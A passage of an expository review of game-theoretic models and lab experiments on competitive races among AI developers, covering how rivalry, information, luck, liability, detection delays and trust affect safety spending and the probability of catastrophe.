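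With *v* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers race, and enforcing safety would make them worse off. Above 78 per cent, they tend to become careful without regulation. Between the two, they would all earn more by being safe, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps.

This middle range contains both games from the earlier two-company example. The race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and a coordination game from 67 to 78 per cent. The upper threshold rises with more developers in each race, reaching 94 per cent with five, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless and wins.

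In a long race, the final prize is so distant that revenue per round determines which strategy does better. If nobody discovers carelessness, two unsafe developers each keep *b*/2 with probability 1 − *r*, while two safe ones each earn *b*/2 − *c*. Carelessness is better for both if *r*, the risk of losing everything, is less than 2*c*/*b*, the share of revenue that safety costs. Han and colleagues mostly set *b* at 4 and *c* at 1, so safety takes half of each developer's revenue and the threshold is 50 per cent. Yet safety can prevail at risks of 25 per cent or more when some developers copy their rival's last move. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers are more careful than is good for their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range, and that stricter monitoring would make matters worse.

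That conclusion depends heavily on the cost of precautions. If they took 5 per cent of revenue instead of half, developers would gain from carelessness only at risks below 5 per cent. The conclusion also depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues consider setbacks that hurt other developers in the race, but not outsiders. If each setback cost outsiders nine times what it cost the developer, carelessness in a short race would be worthwhile only at risks below about 3 per cent instead of 33, leaving aside what outsiders might gain from getting the technology sooner. The model is therefore better suited to showing when developers act against their own joint interest than to deciding when the public should let them race.

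All of these developers compete on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks of up to about a thousand, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. Giving everyone four neighbours changes almost nothing. Giving a few developers, called hubs, far more links than the rest makes carelessness considerably rarer in the middle range of short races. This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub, so an unsafe hub soon faces unsafe rivals and earns less, while a safe hub ends up with safe rivals and earns more.

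The researchers then made the best-connected developers always choose safety. In short races, this led many others to choose safety in the middle range, but it had much less effect where racing did no harm. In long races, one always-safe developer in a thousand, at the largest hub, was usually enough to make everyone choose safety, even where they would have earned more by taking risks.

The effect nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, so the result does not show that unequal size in itself makes an industry safer. Hubs matter because they earn more by competing in many markets, and other developers copy high earners. A handful of frontier developers that all watch one another may also behave differently from a thousand firms that copy their neighbours.

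### Narrow leads and shared disasters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so every cut to safety is valuable to a developer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), includes luck, so a small lead raises a developer's chance of winning only a little. For most values in their model, the race becomes safer as luck matters more, because cutting corners on safety gives a developer less advantage.

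Luck also changes how information affects safety. When small leads are decisive, it is less safe for developers to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. When luck makes small leads less decisive, public knowledge is often safer, because developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the fiercer competition between those who learn that they are close. The warning against sharing information about capabilities is therefore much less certain than the finding that rivalry reduces safety.

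Being first may also be worth less than these models assume. RAND, an American research organisation, treats it as an open question when a temporary technological lead becomes a lasting one, and warns that governments that misjudge this could overreact to leads that would fade anyway. If a late developer can still catch up, a rival's success harms it less. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this means a lower *e*, provided that developers realise they can catch up.

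Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it. They assume that an early release, considered by itself, loses money on average. Firms maximising their joint profit might therefore wait, while competing firms may both release early to avoid coming second. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one product proves safe, the other probably will too, and having been first then pays off.

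Competition can also delay release in this model. An early release reveals whether the technology is dangerous, so a rival with a similar product can learn this without releasing its own. If testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release first, and there can be fewer early releases than would maximise their joint profit. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, the outcome changes from hasty release to excessive waiting, and then to no early release, with or without competition.

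The models also differ on who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster, but everyone suffers from it. Emery and colleagues assume that the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster, and find that this increases the danger. This is because losers tend to be weaker teams, which are less careful, and because each developer can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

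*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loss from a disaster that would hit every developer cancels out of the decision to race, because a developer suffers it whether it or its rival gets there first. This is exactly true only if the disaster is equally likely in both cases. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race, while one that believes it is less careful has a reason to hold back. Han and colleagues similarly find that making setbacks hurt rivals as well hardly changes behaviour in short races, because a careful developer would lose the prize anyway and so has little more to lose from a setback.

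### When safety also sells

Reducing safety makes a developer faster or richer in most of these models, but customers may prefer a product that works reliably. Suppose that in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team recovers a fraction *k* of the progress it gives up for safety, through extra sales, easier permissions or fewer breakdowns. The winner is then the team with the highest *c* − (1 − *k*)*s*. Dividing by 1 − *k* gives the original race with μ/(1 − *k*) in place of μ, so recovering this progress has the same effect as making skill more important.

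With two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, the risk falls from 25 per cent to zero when teams have no information, from 50 to 15 per cent when they know their own capability, and from 52 to 30 per cent when they know every team's capability. With five teams instead of two, the risk with no information is 40 per cent rather than zero. Once *k* reaches 1, teams no longer give up any progress by being safe. Every team then chooses complete safety, so more competitors, more enmity and more information no longer increase the danger.

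Even then, competition cannot make developers safer than a monopolist in this model. A single team already chooses complete safety, because it has no rivals and would bear all the harm from a disaster. Competition could improve safety only in a model where the monopolist starts out taking too few precautions, perhaps because its customers have no alternative or because most of the harm falls on others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) accordingly treats reduced safety as one possible result of competition, and lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change that result.

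Han and colleagues include something close to customer demand for safety by assuming that nobody uses an unsafe developer's product in a round when its unsafe behaviour is discovered. In long races, a high chance of discovery largely eliminates unsafe behaviour. In short races it makes almost no difference, even if the developer also loses its revenue in later rounds, because it can still win the final prize. Disqualifying unsafe developers from the prize would work better. In the short race with *v* at 1.5 and a 50 per cent risk of a setback, a 56 per cent chance of disqualification would be enough to make safe behaviour spread, and a lower chance would be enough if the safe rival then received the prize.

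Demand for safety also depends on the kind of safety. A business will pay for software that does not delete its files, because it would suffer the loss itself. It has much less reason to pay for software that is slightly less likely to help cause an epidemic elsewhere. Customers do not always buy even what is in their own interests, as the preference for flattering chatbots suggests. So *k* could be above 1 for failures that customers notice and near zero for harm to strangers. A developer under pressure might then move effort from preventing such harm to preventing noticeable failures, which would make its products more reliable but increase the risk of catastrophe.

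Liability could make developers take harm to strangers into account, though making them pay for all of it is not necessarily best. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases a product at the best time for the public when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, the firm should pay for one-fifth of the harm. Full liability would delay a useful product too long, because the firm would pay for all the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. With two firms, the same rule aligns only their joint interest with the public's, and each may still release too early in order to be first.

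## Models of whether rivals can stop together

A firm that slows down may be able to see whether its rivals follow, but in most of the models so far, developers choose once and cannot react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can react. It starts from remarks at Davos by the heads of two AI companies, who said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

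In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has. Its profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing also exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends only on the level of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology that the leader might reach at any moment while advancing.

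### When a firm should stop

Suppose that a firm's rival has already stopped, and that the firm itself earns a profit of π a year. If it stops now, it will earn π every year from now on, which is worth π/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. Suppose instead that it advances for a short time *dt* and then stops. It earns π*dt* in the meantime. Its permanent profit grows by a proportion *G* per unit of time, but discounting reduces the value of that profit at rate *r* and the risk of disaster reduces it at rate λ. Advancing is therefore worth

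π*dt* + (π/*r*)(1 + *G dt* − *r dt* − λ*dt*) = (π/*r*)(1 + (*G* − λ)*dt*).

This is more than π/*r* only if *G* is greater than λ. Writing *x* for the firm's own level of technology, the firm should stop when

(1/π) ∂π/∂*x* ≤ λ(*x*),

that is, when the proportional gain in profit from advancing no longer exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate drops out because the profit earned along the way exactly makes up for the wait.

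The gain from advancing also depends on the rival's level, so the condition gives different results for different rivals. Fudenberg and Koh use two of these results to bound how far the leader advances when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped.

The lower bound is the point at which a "monopolist", meaning a firm whose rival never advances, would stop. By assumption, a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to advance as the monopolist.

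The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop there too. This belief is too optimistic because the rival is still moving, so if a firm that holds it would stop, a realistic firm should too. Each firm also knows that if it stops at that point, the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Neither firm therefore needs to fear being left behind, and the leader does not go past this point in any equilibrium.

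### An illustration

The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from the paper. Let a firm at level *x* with a rival at level *y* earn

π = (1 + *x*)²/(2 + *x* + *y*).

This is a market worth 1 + *x*, multiplied by the firm's share of the two firms' combined technology. Let λ be 0.1 at every level. The proportional gain from advancing is

2/(1 + *x*) − 1/(2 + *x* + *y*).

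The lower bound comes from setting *y* to 0 and the gain to 0.1, which gives *x*² − 7*x* − 28 = 0, so *x* is about 9.8. The upper bound comes from setting *y* equal to *x*. The gain is then 3/(2(1 + *x*)), which falls to 0.1 at *x* = 14. The chance of a disaster before level *x* is 1 − e^(−0.1*x*).

A useful comparison for these points is the one the firms would choose if a contract bound them to stop at the same moment. With both at level *x*, each earns (1 + *x*)/2, so advancing together brings a proportional gain of only 1/(1 + *x*), which falls to 0.1 at *x* = 9.

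| | Leader's final level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms bound to stop together** | 9 | 59% |
| **Lower bound without a contract** | 9.8 | 63% |
| **Upper bound without a contract** | 14 | 75% |

Most of the risk in this example would remain without competition. A single firm that owned the whole market and earned 1 + *x* would also stop at 9. By then its profit would be ten times what it was at the start, and a disaster would destroy only its own future profit. If other people also lost nine times as much as the firms in a disaster, counting their losses would multiply λ by ten in the stopping condition, and the joint stopping point would fall from 9 to zero.

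Competition makes matters worse because part of what each firm gains by advancing comes from its rival. When the firms are at the same level, a third of the proportional gain is market share taken from the other, and that third cancels out if both advance. Between levels 9 and 14, the situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, since both firms would rather stop together, but if one stops, the other gains by going on. For example, if one stops at 12, the other continues to about 13.7. Beyond 14, the firms are in a coordination game, and being able to see each other is enough to keep them from going further.

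The firms themselves lose little by going too far. Racing from level 9 to level 14 raises each firm's profit by half but carries a 39 per cent chance of disaster, and the net effect is to reduce the expected value of the business by at most 9 per cent. The firms therefore have only a weak motive to negotiate a treaty, even though the overall probability of disaster rises from 59 to 75 per cent.

The example also assumes that the firms know λ. If both believed it was 0.05 when it was really 0.1, the upper bound would rise from 14 to 29, and the probability of disaster at that bound would be about 94 per cent.

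### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground while the other keeps advancing, and the danger continues because the leader is still advancing. If the average delay is too long, no firm gains by stopping first. Racing until disaster strikes is then an equilibrium, though there can be others in which both firms stop.

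In an example of this, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 through its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 through its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1. The hazard rate is 1, so if time is measured in years, the chance of disaster in the first year of racing is 63 per cent. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74 years.

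With these numbers, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 years. The limit is so generous because the danger is so extreme that racing is worth very little. In general the limit is

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α),

where α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. Greater danger makes a long delay more tolerable. Impatience makes it less so, because the reward for stopping comes only after the rival has noticed and responded.

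With a shorter delay, the firms in this example always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. A firm that holds out gains only the extra progress it makes before its rival notices, so faster detection reduces that gain. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions on profits and risk, the expected distance by which the leader overshoots the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

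Detection in this model is slow but never wrong. Real monitors would also have to deal with false alarms, and with a rival that stops for a month and then starts again.

### When a firm doubts its rival

The results so far assume that each firm knows the other is rational. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that think their rival might never stop. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, in which case the rival would stop if it learned that the firm had stopped.

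At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops will probably stop alone. At intermediate trust, rational firms may all stop at an agreed moment, or they may race for ever because none will stop first. At high trust, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race on, so certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium. In the example above, with an average delay of two years, the low-trust zone ends at about 9 per cent and the high-trust zone begins at about 17 per cent.

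Those figures are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Firms need more trust when the danger is lower. At an average delay of one year, reducing the hazard rate from 1 to 0.6 raises the trust needed to escape the low zone from 11 to 25 per cent.

Faster detection gives a firm more reason to stop first, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to stop at a set moment and wait for proof that its rival has stopped, since the proof arrives sooner and waiting costs less. The table applies the paper's formulas to a firm whose trust is about 8 per cent, with values in years of current profit.

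| Average delay in detection | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both race for ever** | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| **Stop at the agreed moment** | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| **Break the agreement and wait for proof** | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| **Stop first, with no agreement** | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

At three years, a firm does better to stop as agreed than to wait for proof, so an agreement can hold. At one year, waiting for proof is better, so each firm waits for the other, and both race until disaster because stopping first is still worse than racing. At six months, stopping first becomes better than racing.

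The improvement at six months is modest, since the model guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing for ever is at most about 90 per cent. Even almost instant detection lowers that limit only to about 30 per cent. The harmful effect is also limited, because in this example faster detection hurts before it helps only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, it never destroys an agreement before making it worthwhile to be the first to stop. The result is a reason for caution about partial improvements in monitoring where trust is very low, but not a general argument against monitoring.

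### Information about capability and about stopping

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Their model does not include stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a later model in which both firms advance at the same known speed, Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can be endless when each firm lacks information about whether the other has stopped.

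A second model suggests that regulators often can't rely on publishing only who has stopped while keeping capabilities secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, including by pausing and resuming. Meanwhile, safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Danger arises whenever the leading firm is above that level, and it persists during a pause until the safe level catches up.

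When both firms are exactly at the safe level, they can either race ahead or keep pace with safety. If their profits would grow at a rate of α − β at full speed, slowing to safety's speed, *g*, reduces that rate by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Keeping pace is worth more to them only if the hazard from racing is at least as large as this reduction. For example, if profits would grow by 20 per cent a year at full speed and safety advances at half that speed, the hazard must be at least 10 per cent a year.

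At low hazards, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are, and at high hazards, only pacing is. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may move some way above the safe level and then pause until safety or its rival draws level. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing, but even safety research that advances almost as fast as the firms can does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

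Firms can sustain pacing in this model because each can respond when the other speeds up. But if a firm's new capability stays hidden until deployment, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking the arrangement more attractive. Firms that are trying to hold back together may therefore need to publish their capabilities, since these show whether each has kept to the slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that such publication may be dangerous among teams with no prospect of restraint.

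The second model also removes a convenient assumption of the first, that danger ends when firms stop. *Racing to Ruin* itself considers what happens if risk persists after a stop. A firm then bears the present level of danger whether it stops or not, so only the growth of danger gives it a reason to stop, and the stopping condition becomes

(1/π) ∂π/∂*x* ≤ λ′(*x*)/(*r* + λ(*x*)),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with technology. In the illustration with λ fixed at 0.1, λ′ is zero and the firms would never stop. A higher but equally steep hazard even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect.

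### How much of the speed comes from the contest

The models by Fudenberg and Koh show when firms can stop, but not how much of a race's speed comes from rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to estimate this for three AI laboratories. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable, and keeps that share throughout. The share for safety research stays at 5 per cent.

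A month's delay lets safety research accumulate but also lengthens exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If the net effect is to reduce total hazard by *V*, a racing laboratory accepts the delay only when

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*P*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *P* is the part of the industry's value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. A common rule that slowed every laboratory equally would need only *V* ≥ *r* to serve their joint interest.

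In the paper's main case, a month's delay is justified under the common rule if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, a threshold that reflects impatience. Each laboratory requires a further 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The contest for leadership adds another 7.5, so a laboratory would accept the delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 points.

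| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing laboratories** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest, but each counts all the hazard it adds** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest, but each counts a third of it** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If laboratories already counted all the hazard they added, removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The share depends on which cause is removed first because the two reinforce each other: a laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the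 improvement.

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of laboratories come from a scenario worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of the industry. The paper also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to the value that produces this share. At that value, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest looks powerful largely because impatience and disregard for others' losses are not enough to produce the assumed speed.

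That inference weakens if the technology is less dangerous. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push laboratories past the assumed speed without any contest. The paper cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe range from 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates do not assume development at full speed. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much of the speed to blame on competition.

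The common rule in the table also nearly halts capability research, and progress continues mainly because computing power keeps growing. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 per cent. If one laboratory alone adopted the rule's pace, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability would fall only to 57 per cent.

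In the model, if every laboratory immediately published all its advances in capability, they would all slow to the common rule's pace without being forced to. None could get ahead, and each would take into account the full hazard from its research, because that research would move everyone forward. Publication would give rivals the advance itself as well as the knowledge of who is ahead. However, the result requires complete and immediate publication, and it does not account for foreign rivals, who would also read what the laboratories published.

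The paper applies the same model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by going faster. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, although they would respond by putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would reduce the probability to about 4 per cent.

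A fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, but it depends on the model's assumption that audits increase safety research fivefold. The conclusion about speed depends on another assumption, that laboratories choose one pace for the whole period. Under that assumption, a company that breaks a pledge to slow down never faces retaliation, so no such pledge can hold. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can retaliate, and restraint can hold without a binding rule if the hazard is high enough and progress is visible. Audits that showed each company how fast the others were advancing could make such restraint easier, but the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

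## Experiments and role-play of technology races

Formal models predict what a developer would do if it always chose the best response to its rivals. But people may miscalculate, hold grudges or enjoy taking risks. In an experiment, a researcher can set the payoffs of a race, have people play it for money and record every choice.

### A race in steps and half-steps

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a race online and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing with the other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round,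 for an average of nine rounds. Players could see each other's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

Unsafe also paid better in each round, whatever the rival did.

| Points earned in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, they split it. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine ran a 20 per cent risk.

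Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe each earn half the prize plus nine points, or 59 points. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe is certain to win. She collects 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points if she avoids a setback, so at a maximum risk of 60 per cent her expected score is 0.4 × 121.6, or about 49. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

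| Expected points over nine rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always Unsafe against always Safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always Safe against always Unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **One Unsafe round against always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If players had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, Unsafe would be the better choice at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whatever the rival chose. Two Unsafe players would also earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the race would be a coordination game, and both players could choose Safe if each expected the other to.

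The last row of the table shows why restraint is much more fragile when players choose afresh in every round. One Unsafe round gives a player a lead of half a step, which turns half the prize into the whole prize. It exposes her to only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even at the 90 per cent maximum she can expect

(100 + 8 + 2.4) × (1 − 0.9/9) ≈ 99 points,

compared with 59 for staying Safe. To make this single lapse unprofitable, it would have to carry a risk of about 47 per cent by itself, instead of 10.

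The rival then has a reason to respond. If the first player plays Unsafe in round one and Safe afterwards, a rival who remains Safe ends up with about 9 points at the 90 per cent maximum. Playing Unsafe once restores the tie and is worth 54 points to her, while playing it twice puts her ahead and is worth 89. Neither player would gain by playing Unsafe in every round against a Safe opponent, yet they can slide into a race through small steps that each benefit the player taking them at the time. An agreement between real developers could have the same weakness if its inspectors could detect only large-scale cheating.

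The temptation depends partly on the rule that any lead wins the whole prize. If luck also mattered, a half-step lead would only improve a player's chance of winning. At the 90 per cent maximum, a lapse would still benefit her if it raised that chance from 50 to about 55 per cent. Small lapses would therefore lose their appeal only if luck mattered so much that a half-step lead barely improved her chance of winning.

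The game also differs from most of the races that worry people because only a winner can suffer a setback. Someone who lost an actual race to build a dangerous technology might still suffer from the winner's accident. In the game, it can be better to lose at the maximum risk of 90 per cent. A player who starts Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, with 16.6 points and no risk, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

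### How people played

Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also measured each person's willingness to gamble beforehand, by offering a choice of six bets, and expected it to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

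Neither prediction held. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent at the 90 per cent maximum. A winner who chose Unsafe that often at the 90 per cent maximum would have had about an even chance of losing everything. Participants who picked riskier bets were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

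The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people were not playing as the original model predicted. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and a direct comparison suggests the difference is probably not due to chance. But the researchers recruited this group separately, after the other two, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble.

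The study takes its title from exploratory findings, patterns the researchers looked for after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after a rival did.

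People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The coefficient was 0.291 in a simple regression, which would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 57 per cent. In the fullest regression, it fell to 0.217 and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, so a player one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. The relationship also depended on the previous round. After both players had chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficient was +0.205, so a player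 who was behind was less likely to choose Unsafe again. One possible reason is that Unsafe moves create leads, so the players in front are often those who were most willing to take risks from the start.

Even the response to the rival is less certain than it first appears. The researchers' pre-planned model gives it a coefficient of only 0.282, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Because that model allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, it may attribute to the pair some of the effect of the players responding to each other. The other regressions may instead count some of the pair's general level as a response to the rival. None of these coefficients establishes cause, since each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

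The study has a more basic limit as a test of whether competition makes people careless. Domingos and Han changed the risk, but every participant had a rival, so the results show how people respond to a rival's actions but not what they would have done without one. A suitable comparison would offer a lone player the same choices and a prize for progress.

### Gambling with and without a contest

Economists have made that kind of comparison with simpler gambles. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units of experimental money in each of nine rounds. The students chose how much to stake on a bet with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times it.

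Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in three-person tournaments, in which only the student with the most money at the end won a prize. Expected earnings were roughly the same in both arrangements. The researchers also varied whether students placed bets and saw results every round or every three rounds. Students in tournaments also saw their opponents' results.

| Average stake out of 100 | No contest | Tournament |
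|---|---|---|
| **Results every round** | 49 | 60 |
| **Results every three rounds** | 59 | 55 |

Competition increased risk-taking when students saw results every round. When students saw results less often, competition seems to have reduced risk-taking, though over all nine rounds this difference could be due to chance. Some of the paper's tests count several decisions from one student as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. But the main pattern, that the effect of competition depends on how often people see results, also appears in a regression that corrects for this.

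Students who were behind took more risk than those in front, and the further behind they were, the more they staked. The journal version, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), describes the effect of feedback more cautiously. It reports that frequent results stop making people more careful once they are in a tournament, and tend to make them less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In the tournaments, students who saw the scores more often did take more risk, at least in the first six rounds. But they also made decisions more often, so the effect may not come from information about rivals alone.

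Taking more risk was not necessarily a mistake in this experiment. A stake of 100 gained about 17 on average, so students who were not in a contest earned more on average by betting more. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, therefore designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Risk-taking fell significantly when there were fewer contestants, and when the researchers stopped showing everyone what each round's winner had done. These results fit the view that more intense competition leads to more recklessness, although they only compare stronger contests with weaker ones.

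In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had the same people gamble with and without an opponent. Each participant watched a number that started at 15 and changed by one four times a second, falling more often than it rose. Participants could stop at any time and had to stop if the number reached zero. With an opponent, the person who stopped at the higher number won a fixed prize.

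Such a contest rewards gambling on something that loses value on average. If both players stop immediately, each has an even chance of winning. A player who waits for the number to reach 16 may have a better than even chance of getting there before it falls far, and so of beating an opponent who stopped at 15. If it never reaches 16, she may end up with almost nothing, but she would have earned no more by losing narrowly. Without an opponent, waiting has no such advantage, and a participant who wanted the best chance of a reward should have stopped immediately.

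Participants took risks in the contest, as the theory predicts, but they behaved in much the same way without an opponent. When the number tended to fall fastest, they were more likely to stop at once in the contest than on their own. There was some evidence that rivalry made them hold on longer when the number tended to fall at a moderate rate, where contestants in theory have the strongest incentive to gamble. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people have some taste for risk itself, which a contest can displace as well as add to. A researcher who had run only the contest might have attributed all the risk-taking to competition.

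In a survey of related work, Embrey and colleagues report that Kirchler and co-workers found more risk-taking among both students and finance professionals when a tournament determined their pay. Ranking people by performance without a tournament prize increased risk-taking among the professionals but not the students. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka in which one contestant had a head start, and those who were behind tended to take greater risks. The experiment's main result compares people in different positions within a contest, so it supports the idea that people who are behind take more risks, but it doesn't show how much risk they would take if nobody were ahead of them.

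The contest experiments support the claim that competition can increase risk-taking, but not that it always does. They leave out much that matters to a company developing a dangerous technology. Participants gambled with small sums the experimenters had given them, and nobody else suffered when a gamble failed. Someone responsible for thousands of employees or for public safety might be more cautious, while a founder whose company will fail unless it catches up might take more risks.

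### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly use AI systems to help make decisions, so it matters in practice how these systems would behave in a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race that Domingos and Han designed. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 sets of moves per model with the moves of 340 human participants.

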